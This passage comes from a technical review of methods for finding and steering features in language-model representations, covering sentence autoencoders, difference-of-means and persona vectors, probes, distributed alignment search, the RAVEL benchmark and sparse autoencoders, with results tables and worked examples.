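### Separating the regions with an invertible network

Overlapping regions can explain some of this drift, so Zhang tried to separate them. Zhang froze an ordinary BERT–GPT-2 autoencoder and trained an invertible network to map the autoencoder's representations to a new space. An invertible network's outputs can be converted back exactly into its inputs, so a representation can be edited in the new space and then converted back into one that the original decoder can read.

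In the supervised version, training moves each sentence's code towards the centre of its role-and-content group. Some groups are small, so Zhang generated extra examples by averaging two codes from the same group and varying the result. Zhang kept only the sentences in which the parser found the right role and content.

The table shows how accurately classifiers could tell the groups apart and how smoothly sentences changed between two endpoints. The smoothness score is the semantic distance between the endpoints divided by the total distance travelled, so higher is better.

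| Model | Agent (nearest neighbours) | Agent (naive Bayes) | Predicate (nearest neighbours) | Predicate (naive Bayes) | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus | 0.972 | 0.934 | 0.911 | 0.865 | 0.220 |
| invertible network, no labels | 0.938 | 0.958 | 0.869 | 0.873 | 0.251 |
| invertible network, labels | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.282 |

The small gains in accuracy are what one would expect from training on the same labels. The unsupervised network also did slightly worse on smoothness than the autoencoder it was built on, which scored 0.259.

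Interpolation gives better evidence about control. Between "humans require freshwater for survival" and "animals require food to survive", Optimus kept the predicate "require" in five of ten intermediate sentences and also produced "humans convert food into animal prey". The supervised network kept the predicate in all ten. Across 200 random pairs that shared a role and its content, the supervised network also preserved the shared feature more often than Optimus, especially for predicates. However, preserving a feature that both endpoints share is easier than changing one role to a chosen value while keeping the rest.

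### A code for each token

Optimus encodes a whole sentence in one vector. Zhang's T5VQVAE instead gives each token (a word or piece of a word) its own code. Its encoder, taken from the language model T5, produces a vector for each token. The model replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and T5's decoder reconstructs the sentence from those entries. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also moves the codebook entries and the encoder's vectors towards each other.

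Unlike noise and a variational penalty, the codebook limits information by having a finite number of entries. With 1,024 entries, for instance, each token's code could carry at most 10 bits, and a longer sentence would get more codes.

This arrangement suits edits to a single role, since replacing the entry for "animals" leaves the other entries untouched. However, the other words in the output may still change. T5's encoder combines information from the whole sentence in every vector, so the entry for "require" may depend partly on "animals", and the decoder uses all the entries to generate each word. Token codes are less convenient for factors such as sentiment or voice, which involve many words, because the codebook does not mark which entries have to change together.

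### Larger decoders and reconstruction errors

The decoders above are small by current standards. *LangVAE and LangSpace* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to use larger ones with less computation. The software leaves the pretrained encoder and decoder unchanged and trains only the parts that connect them. It projects the latent code into extra keys and values in the decoder's memory of earlier positions. For decoders with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the trained parts were 2% to 8% of the decoder's size.

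They combined three encoders with four decoders and trained each pair with and without role labels as extra encoder input. All 24 models used 128 latent variables and the same 12,496 explanatory sentences, 99% of them for training. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the reconstruction shares with the original, and 1 is a perfect match. The "shared-factor score" comes from the same classifier test used in the 2021 evaluation.

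| Encoder | Decoder | BLEU | BLEU, role labels | Shared-factor score | Shared-factor score, role labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | GPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| BERT | Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| BERT | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| BERT | Mistral, 7B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Flan-T5 | GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Flan-T5 | Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
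| Flan-T5 | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Flan-T5 | Mistral, 7B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Stella | GPT-2 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Stella | Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Stella | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Stella | Mistral, 7B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

A larger decoder did not reliably help. The best reconstruction came from the smallest pair, which also had the lowest shared-factor score in the table. Role labels improved reconstruction for every decoder except Mistral, but they raised the shared-factor score in only seven of twelve pairs. The table has one figure per setting, and random seeds had large effects in earlier comparisons, so small differences mean little. The evaluation used 200 sentences, some from the training set, so the reconstruction scores are probably inflated.

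Reconstruction errors matter a great deal for edits to single words. The usual BLEU formula counts matching sequences of up to four words, so a nine-word sentence scores about 0.60 if only the middle word is wrong and about 0.86 if only the last word is wrong. An average of 0.84 could mean one wrong word in nearly every sentence, or perfect copies of most sentences and serious errors in a few. In either case, encoding and decoding a sentence without editing it would sometimes change its meaning.

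An interpolation by Carvalho and colleagues shows such errors even with an 8-billion-parameter Llama decoder, trained on about a million dictionary definitions. The interpolation runs from "a primary schooler" to "a college student", and the decoded phrases pass sensibly through junior school and high school. But the first decoded phrase is "a primary school" and the last is "a student", so the model loses part of the meaning near both ends.

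### Short sentences and the missing comparison with prompting

Most of these models were trained only on short sentences. *LlaMaVAE* (2023) also paired a 7-billion-parameter decoder with a sentence code, and trained it on four corpora whose sentences averaged between 8 and 12 words, with an average of nine in the collection of science explanations. A fixed-size vector has to hold more information as sentences get longer, and a long sentence may have several predicates, each with its own agent and object. Chen and colleagues found that parsing with their syntax codes was less accurate for longer sentences, though longer sentences also had fewer close matches to copy from. Zhang leaves idioms and sentences with complex clauses to later work.

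The published comparisons also omit the obvious alternative of asking a modern language model to change one role and keep the rest. Zhang compares smoothness with eight earlier autoencoders, and Carvalho and colleagues compare their encoder and decoder pairs with one another. Zhang did use prompts in a separate experiment, but the task was to draw a conclusion from two premises.

Prompting would be a hard baseline to beat for the edits described here. Changing "fire causes chemical change" to "fire means chemical change" only requires replacing one word, with no risk of turning "fire" into "waste". A code could be more useful for gradual changes, or for factors such as tone that affect many words at once, but the experiments on roles and content do not test this.

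## Finding features in a trained language model with contrast data and sparse codes

A sentence autoencoder can garble a sentence even when nobody edits its latent code. Working directly with a language model's representations avoids this because the model already writes fluently and needs no extra decoder, but researchers must still find the features. If they know which factor they want to change, they can write examples that differ in that factor and compare their representations. Otherwise, they can train a sparse autoencoder and look through the directions it finds.

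### Writing contrast data

A template is a sentence with a gap, such as "___ is in the continent of". Filling the gap with Paris and then Tokyo gives two inputs that differ only in the city, and a table of facts supplies the right answers. Because every example has the same wording, a feature found this way may work only with that wording. Researchers can check for this by testing on templates they held out. They also have to watch how the model splits text into tokens, because a name that takes two tokens shifts the position of everything after it. One task in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate features, uses only names that are a single token in every model tested.

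A grammar can vary sentence structure as well as words, and it labels every factor it controls. But its word lists can introduce unlabelled factors. If the negative adjectives are stronger than the positive ones, intensity changes with sentiment throughout the dataset, and balancing the labelled factors does not remove this correlation.

A second language model can produce contrast data by following an instruction such as "make this review negative and change nothing else". The results are more natural than text generated from a grammar, and the method works for factors like politeness that are hard to write rules for. But the model may also make the review longer or more formal, or fail to make it negative. Researchers can filter the output by length or with a classifier, but this only catches problems they thought to check for.

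### The difference of means

The simplest method takes two groups of texts, say positive and negative sentences, and returns one direction:

1. Run the model on every sentence and record its representation at a chosen layer, for example at the last token.
2. Average the representations of the positive sentences, and separately those of the negative ones.
3. Subtract the negative average from the positive one to get a vector $v$.

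To steer the model, one adds $\alpha v$ to the representation at the same layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the direction.

This goes wrong when another factor is more common in one group. Suppose that positive sentiment adds a vector $a$ to the representation and that a science topic adds a vector $b$:

$$h=h_0+s\,a+k\,b$$

Here $s$ is 1 for positive sentences and 0 for negative ones, $k$ is 1 for sentences about science and 0 for others, and $h_0$ is everything else, which we take to be the same on average in both groups. If 80% of the positive sentences but only 20% of the negative ones are about science, the averages are $h_0+a+0.8b$ and $h_0+0.2b$. Their difference is

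$$v=a+0.6\,b$$

Adding $v$ makes a sentence more positive and also moves it 60% of the way towards science. Collecting more sentences from the same source reduces the random error in $v$ but does not remove the $0.6b$ term.

A synthetic dataset can remove this term by making science equally common in both groups, whatever its share. If science makes up 20% of each group, the averages are $h_0+a+0.2b$ and $h_0+0.2b$, and the difference is exactly $a$. In naturally occurring text with topic labels, one can get the same result by computing the difference separately for science and for other topics, then averaging the two. This method requires a label for every confounding factor and enough examples of the rare combinations.

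Balancing works this well only if the two effects are additive. If positive sentences about science have an additional vector $c$, then a dataset in which half the sentences are about science gives $v=a+0.5c$. The correct vector is $a+c$ for science and $a$ for other topics, so $v$ is off by half of $c$ in both cases.

Contrast pairs also remove the topic, since both sentences in a pair share it, but a flaw in the rewriting also changes the vector $v$. If a model adds an exclamation mark to 30% of its positive versions and to none of its negative ones, $v$ includes 0.3 times the effect of an exclamation mark.

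### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic automated this procedure for character traits. Their method, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model uses that description to write prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that suppress it. The model under study answers both kinds, and the persona vector is the difference between the average representations of the two groups.

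Adding a negative multiple of the vector suppresses the trait without retraining. This could help when fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) has changed a model's character in an unwanted way. Researchers can also monitor a trait by measuring how far the model's representations lie along the vector.

Automation makes contrast data easy to produce, but it doesn't balance the groups on other properties. If the flattering answers are also longer and more enthusiastic than the others, the flattery vector will also contain some length and enthusiasm. Checking for this requires scoring the steered answers for length and enthusiasm as well as flattery.

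Later work extracted vectors for the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. It used one vector for each end of each dimension, ten in all, and combined them to control several traits at once. Combining vectors makes their joint effects easier to predict, but it also adds their side effects together.

### Linear probes

A linear probe takes representations labelled for one factor and learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b_0$ so that

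$$P(\text{positive}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b_0)}}$$

is high for positive sentences and low for negative ones. In the confounded corpus, a probe can do better than the difference of means. If the representation shows sentiment clearly, the probe can ignore the topic, because sentiment alone predicts the label perfectly. If the representation shows sentiment only vaguely, the topic becomes useful evidence. A science sentence in that corpus is four times as likely to be positive as negative (when the two groups are equally large), and training rewards a probe that uses this.

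Mueller and colleagues measured the effect by raising the correlation between positive sentiment and science in their grammar-generated sentences. The probes identified the factors about equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and less well at higher ones, such as the 0.6 in the example above. They still outperformed every sparse autoencoder tested at correlations up to 0.9, so the researchers recommend supervised methods to anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for.

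The best direction for reading a factor may be a poor one for changing it. Let $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(1,1)$, with $s$ and $k$ continuous and $h_0=0$, so that $h=(s+k,\ k)$. A probe reads sentiment by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. But adding $(1,-1)$ to $h$ raises sentiment by 2 and lowers science by 1. Adding $a$ raises sentiment alone, and the difference of means recovers $a$ in balanced data. The two directions coincide only when the vectors for sentiment and science are at right angles. A persona vector used for both monitoring and steering may therefore be poorly suited to one of them.

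### Distributed alignment search

Unlike these two methods, distributed alignment search (DAS) checks what happens to the model's answers while looking for a direction. It uses an interchange intervention, which copies part of a representation from the model's run on a source prompt into its run on a base prompt.

To find the feature for a city's continent, the method takes pairs of prompts with the answer that each swap should produce. For the base "Paris is in the continent of" and the source "Tokyo is a large city", this is "Asia". It also takes a layer, a token position in each prompt and a number of dimensions $m$. It then trains a matrix $R$, whose $m$ rows are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another:

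1. Run the model on the source prompt and record the representation $h_s$.
2. Run it on the base prompt as far as the chosen layer, which gives $h_b$.
3. Replace $h_b$ by $h_b+R^{\top}(Rh_s-Rh_b)$. This copies the source's values along the $m$ directions and leaves the rest of $h_b$ unchanged.
4. Let the model finish, compare its answer with "Asia", and adjust $R$ to make "Asia" more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.

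After training on many pairs, the rows of $R$ span the feature's subspace. The original version of the method learned a rotation of the whole representation and swapped the first $m$ rotated coordinates, which is equivalent.

In the two-factor code $(t+s,\ t-s)$, where $t$ is tense and $s$ is sentiment, a past, negative base is $(-2,0)$ and a present, positive source is $(2,0)$. A swap along the single direction $R=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ replaces the base's component in that direction with the source's. This adds $(2,2)$ to the base and gives $(0,2)$, which is present and still negative. Swapping the first number instead, with $R=(1,0)$, would give $(2,0)$ and change both factors.

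The choice of pairs determines what a swap can show. *MIB* includes multiple-choice questions in which a model might represent the right answer by its position or by its letter. If the base's answer is D, the fourth choice, and the source's is B, the second, swapping either feature gives B. If the source instead labels its choices P, Q, R and S, and the answer is Q, swapping position gives B and swapping the letter gives Q. With these pairs, DAS could separate the two features in many layers.

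A search can also fail because the model doesn't represent the factor in the expected way. *MIB* looked for a "carry the one" feature in models doing addition. Replacing the feature's value in 17 + 25 with its value from 30 + 47, where there is no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS produced the predicted answer in at most 35% of cases on Gemma-2 and 65% on Llama-3.1, two small open models. The models may have no such feature, or may store it in a way that no set of directions can isolate.

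### The RAVEL benchmark

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested whether such methods can change one attribute of a thing and leave its other attributes alone. Their dataset has five types of entity:

| Entity type | Entities | Templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | 3,552 | 150 | continent, country, language, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field, gender, birth year, country of birth, year of the award |
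| verb | 986 | 60 | meaning, pronunciation, past tense, singular form |
| physical object | 563 | 60 | colour, size, texture, biological category |
| occupation | 799 | 50 | industry, duty, place of work, gender bias |

Some prompts ask for an attribute of an entity, either in a plain sentence or in a computer data format. Others are Wikipedia sentences that only mention the entity. The researchers mostly used questions that the model answers correctly.

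The benchmark calculates two scores for each attribute. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value, as when the model places Paris in Asia. The isolation score is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value for another attribute, such as French for the language of Paris. The overall score is the average of the two.

On this scale, a method would score about 50 either by leaving the model unchanged (0 for cause, 100 for isolation) or by changing every attribute on every swap (100 for cause, 0 for isolation), so only scores above 50 are evidence of selective control.

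Ordinary DAS trains only for the cause score, so Huang and colleagues added the other attributes to its objective. For a target attribute $A$ and the set $O$ of other attributes, their multi-task version minimises

$$L_{\text{change}}(A)+\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{A'\in O}L_{\text{keep}}(A')$$

The first term penalises swaps that fail to give $A$ the source's value. The second penalises swaps that alter the answer about another attribute.

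Eight methods were tested on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each intervened at the last token of the entity's name. The table gives each method's score at its best layer, averaged over entity types. One test used entities absent from training, and the other used new templates. "PCA" finds the directions along which representations vary most, and a "mask" selects individual numbers in the representation to swap.

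| Method | Signal used to find the features | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole representation | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | none | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| sparse autoencoder | none | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| linear probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| mask | answers after swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| multi-task mask | answers after swaps | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | answers after swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
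| multi-task DAS | answers after swaps | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Multi-task DAS scored highest on both tests, using about 4% of the representation's dimensions. On new entities, though, it scored only 10 points higher than doing nothing, so its control is far from complete. The sparse autoencoder scored below 50, perhaps partly because a swap through it replaces the whole representation with an imperfect copy, which can disturb other answers. A classifier also chose the autoencoder's features by how well they predicted an attribute, not by the effect of changing them.

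The multi-task objective had the clearest effect on cities. With ordinary DAS, swapping any attribute's feature also tended to change the continent and the time zone, which the multi-task version largely prevented. Country and language remained hard to separate, as did latitude and longitude, and all five supervised methods examined had difficulty with these pairs. Language and continent could be separated. Isolation of the country feature also varied by layer, rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

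The isolation score treats all such spillover as a fault, which is debatable. A city's country determines its continent, so a model edited to place Paris in Japan becomes inconsistent if it still places Paris in Europe. Someone correcting a fact would therefore want the continent to change too, though someone testing whether the model stores country and continent separately would not.

### Later results on the benchmark

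DAS requires the researcher to choose the token positions. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to choose them. This network takes a description such as "the country of a city", along with the model's representations of both prompts, and outputs the positions and the directions to swap. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it averaged 84.7 across the five entity types, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS.

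| Entity type | Cause, multi-task DAS | Isolation, multi-task DAS | Cause, HyperDAS | Isolation, HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | 55.8 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 93.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 | 93.5 | 55.4 | 95.1 |
| occupation | 50.7 | 88.1 | 50.4 | 99.1 |
| physical object | 85.0 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| verb | 74.3 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 98.9 |

The gains are large for cities and verbs. For laureates and occupations, swaps still changed the target only about half the time. These results come from a separate network for each entity type; a single network for all five types averaged 80.7. In the example for which Sun and colleagues report compute, HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much as multi-task DAS.

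A more flexible search could also build a way to force the answer instead of finding a feature. Sun and colleagues discuss this risk and took precautions against it, such as withholding from the second network's input which attribute the base prompt asks about. With that information, the network could intervene only when the question matched the target. There is still reason for doubt, because for three-token city names the best version usually read the attribute from the last token and wrote it to the second-last. If an attribute has one location, reading and writing should both use it. A version constrained to treat the two prompts alike averaged 76.9, hardly better than multi-task DAS.

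*MIB* reran part of the benchmark on cities, with prompts balanced so that half the swaps should change the answer. On Gemma-2, DAS at its best layer produced the expected answer in 85% of cases for continent, 67% for country and 70% for language. The researchers also trained a mask to select the features from publicly available sparse autoencoders whose swaps worked best. This gave 72%, 56% and 59%, while the same kind of mask on the model's raw activations gave 71%, 65% and 58%. Poor feature selection therefore can't fully explain the weak result for sparse autoencoders in 2024. The paper notes that results from the steering benchmark AxBench are consistent with this.

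In a later competition based on *MIB*, one team improved on existing methods for locating features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gains to low-dimensional and non-linear maps of the representation. Non-linear maps could find features that linear maps miss, but they are also more flexible, so they can more easily produce the right answer through a computation the model never uses.

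### Sparse autoencoders

All the supervised methods need someone to name the factor first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only a large collection of representations. From each representation $h$ it computes a list of feature values $f$, usually much longer than $h$, and then a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

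$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second keeps most feature values at zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values (Top-K). Others set any value below a learned threshold to zero (JumpReLU). Training produces a dictionary of directions, the columns of $W_d$, and adding a multiple of one column to $h$ steers the corresponding feature. Huang and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on 4,096-dimensional representations.

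The longer list is meant to deal with superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Three concepts can share two numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\ 0),\quad d_2=(-0.5,\ 0.87),\quad d_3=(-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only the first concept is present, $h=(1,0)$. Multiplying $h$ by each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are present, $h=(0.5,\ 0.87)$ and the values after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the first two are half what they should be. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts occur at once, which is why SAEs are trained to find sparse codes. Superposition also limits control, because adding $d_1$ to a representation that contains only the second concept halves the value a later layer would compute for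 that concept along $d_2$.

### Splitting and absorption

A sparsity penalty can favour one feature for a combination of concepts over a separate feature for each. Suppose positive sentiment and science have perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$, each of length 1. A positive sentence about science has the representation $a+b$. Two separate features would each take the value 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. One feature for "positive and about science", with the direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, represents the sentence just as accurately with a single value of about 1.41. This lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$, so training can favour the combined feature if the SAE has room for it.

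Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary spreads one concept over several narrower features, such as "positive about science" and "positive about fantasy". Mueller and colleagues found it throughout their SAEs. Most features responded to only one concept, but a probe typically needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could. Researchers would have to find all ten to steer them together, since steering just one may affect only some sentences.

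In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, an SAE might have features for science and for physics. Since every physics sentence is about science, the physics feature can include the science direction, and the science feature can stay at zero on physics sentences. The reconstruction is still accurate and the code is sparser. But setting the science feature to zero to remove science from the text will not change the physics sentences.

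*C²R* (2026) adds a training constraint that makes features more consistent across examples. This reduced splitting and absorption compared with an ordinary Top-K SAE. Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both but reconstructed the representations less accurately.

These improvements did not make control more selective in the paper's test, a version of RAVEL for SAEs that *SAEBench* (2025) also includes. The test trains a mask to choose which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, then scores the model's answers for cause and isolation. The score was about the same with and without the new constraint. Splitting may matter less here because a trained mask can select the scattered features together, which someone steering a single feature can't do.

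### Sparse autoencoders trained on differences

The sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi and colleagues learns a sparse code for the difference $\delta=h'-h$ between the representations of two texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" share a shape and an object but differ in colour, texture and attractiveness. The shared concepts cancel in the subtraction, so the code has to represent only the three changes.

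The model has the same parts as an SAE but no ReLU, because a concept can change in either direction:

$$c=W_e(\delta-b_d)+b_e,\qquad \hat\delta=W_d c+b_d$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|\delta-\hat\delta\|^2$ while keeping the average of $\sum_i|c_i|$ below a fixed limit. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate steering vector, and a user can see what it does by adding it to the model's representations and reading the output. Nobody has to label which concepts changed in each pair. Under the assumptions about sparse changes discussed earlier, the columns match the true concepts apart from order and scale.

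Joshi and colleagues compared the method with other approaches on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. The scores are mean correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect. "Public SAE" is an SAE that others had trained on a large collection of ordinary text.

| Data | Difference SAE | Public SAE | Top-K SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
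| words, gender changes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| words, up to two changes | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| true and false answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The largest gain over the other SAEs is on correlated concepts. Each pair there changes only one concept, so the correlation across the dataset does not appear within a pair. On the four sets of natural text the probe did best, as one might expect, since it has the labels. The score for biographies varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.21). Using their own sentences, Mueller and colleagues found that difference-based SAEs beat publicly available ones on the small model Pythia-70M but not on Gemma-2.

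To test steering, Joshi and colleagues learned a direction from English to French on words for occupations and applied it to words for household objects. It carried over, while directions from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. They also gave the model openings about professions associated with men, such as chief executive, and added the gender direction as it generated text. Female pronouns became dominant at a lower steering strength than with the public SAE. The direction is therefore effective, but pronoun counts don't show whether the profession, tone or quality of the text also changed.

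## What else changes when one feature is steered

Mueller and colleagues looked for side effects of steering by changing one feature at a time and measuring all four factors in their grammar-generated sentences.

### Four factors measured together

Mueller and colleagues ran the training sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), and trained SAEs on the resulting representations. They used another 1,007 sentences for testing. Three designs used the middle layer: ReLU SAEs, Top-K SAEs, and SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about how a model arranges concepts. Sparse shift autoencoders used the final layer. The researchers also varied how strongly positive sentiment and science were correlated in the training data. They compared the trained SAEs with probes, single neurons, an untrained SAE, and public SAEs trained on large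 collections of ordinary text.

The SAEs scored high on the correlational measures of disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, and low only on completeness, because of feature splitting. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one feature might fail to change its target but would seldom change anything else.

The results contradicted the second expectation. Steering usually moved its target in the right direction, but it also changed many unrelated values. In the table, the first number in each cell is an average, and the number in parentheses is for the best single feature or factor. A selectivity below 1 means the side effects outweigh the intended effect, and an independence below 1 means other features together affect a factor more than its own feature does.

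| SAE | Correlation in training data | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.76 (1.25) |
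| sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.72 (1.21) |

Every average selectivity is below 1. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over the seven to nine values of the other factors, so a typical unrelated value changes about half as much as the target. At the best average in the table, 0.84, a typical unrelated value changes about 15% as much as the target. These figures somewhat overstate the side effects, because a shift in tense counts twice, as a rise for one value and an equal fall for the other.

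Mueller and colleagues point out that the best cases are much better than the averages, and conclude that the SAEs recovered at least one concept selectively. This reading is generous, because even at the highest selectivity, 1.29, the side effects add up to 78% of the intended effect.

Correlated training data don't seem to be the main cause. When the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average selectivity of Top-K SAEs fell on Pythia but rose on Gemma. The ReLU results need some caution because those SAEs were hardly sparse, with between 40% and 50% of their features active on a typical input, compared with less than 1% for the public SAEs. But the Top-K SAEs had only about 2% active on Pythia and 0.6% on Gemma, and their average selectivity was still below 1.

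The measured changes are unlikely to be probe errors, since each probe predicted the other factors no better than chance. However, Mueller and colleagues checked this only on unsteered representations, and a probe may be inaccurate on a steered representation that lies far outside the usual range.

Generated text shows that a feature can match its label only loosely. Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time," with an anecdote about a box of pencils. When the researchers steered a feature for science, Gemma wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. This story is closer to science, but it is also about illness and would probably seem sadder to most readers.

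The test by Mueller and colleagues covers only four discrete factors. They present it as a way to study why steering fails, and leave measuring how often it fails for larger benchmarks. Measuring more factors could only have lowered the selectivity of these features, but SAEs trained on more varied text might learn different features.

### Why additive effects can still be unselective

Steering the features had side effects, but the combined effect of steering two together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues tested pairs of features at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times their largest training values. For every SAE, model and correlation they report, the sum predicted the combined effect with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

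This result is compatible with low selectivity because any linear system is additive, however much it mixes its inputs. Suppose a middle layer has two features, $x$ and $y$, and later layers compute

$$\text{tense}=x,\qquad \text{sentiment}=0.5x+y$$

Raising $x$ by 2 raises tense by 2 and sentiment by 1. Raising $y$ by 2 raises sentiment by 2. Raising both by 2 raises tense by 2 and sentiment by 3, which is the sum of the separate effects. The features are at right angles in the middle layer and don't interact, but changing $x$ alone still changes sentiment as well as tense.

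Mueller and colleagues conclude that finding two features in separate subspaces isn't enough to establish that they have separate functions. Researchers have to intervene and look at the output.

Additivity suggests a way to correct side effects by steering several features together. In the example, raising $x$ by 2 and lowering $y$ by 1 changes tense by 2 and leaves sentiment alone. With more factors, one would measure the effect of every feature on every factor and solve linear equations for how much to steer each feature. But this requires each effect to be proportional to the steering strength, including negative strengths, which additivity between features does not guarantee. The features' effects must also differ enough for the equations to have a solution.

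### Features that detect and features that control

Poor steering may occur because researchers usually choose features that detect a concept, and these often aren't the features that control it in the output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They first multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and used the 20 highest-scoring tokens as a description of the feature. A feature's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that also appear in this list.

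To get the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strong steering. Let $p$ be the probability of the best-ranked token from the list, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the amount by which steering raises

$$\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

They calculated both scores for 100 random features from each layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the opposite. Features in between scored low on both.

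A feature from layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair, while strong steering made the model repeat only "hair".

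Choosing features by output score made steering more effective. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a generated text of up to 20 tokens rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This result is partly circular, since the same list of tokens defines both the output score and the measure of success. The token count also doesn't measure side effects.

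The choice of features does more to explain why steering is weak than why it is unselective. When Mueller and colleagues repeated their test with features chosen for their influence on a probe at the final layer, the effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. A feature with more influence on the output can also have more influence on other factors.

Feature splitting also makes it harder to choose which feature to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour are often not the best ones to steer. Features whose directions resemble that of a probe tend to steer about equally well, which suggests steering several related fragments of a concept together.

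### Activations outside the normal range

Steering can also push a representation into a region that the model never reaches on its own. Mueller and colleagues set features to five times their largest training value when they measured selectivity. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. The way the model's later layers handle such representations may reveal little about how those layers handle normal text.

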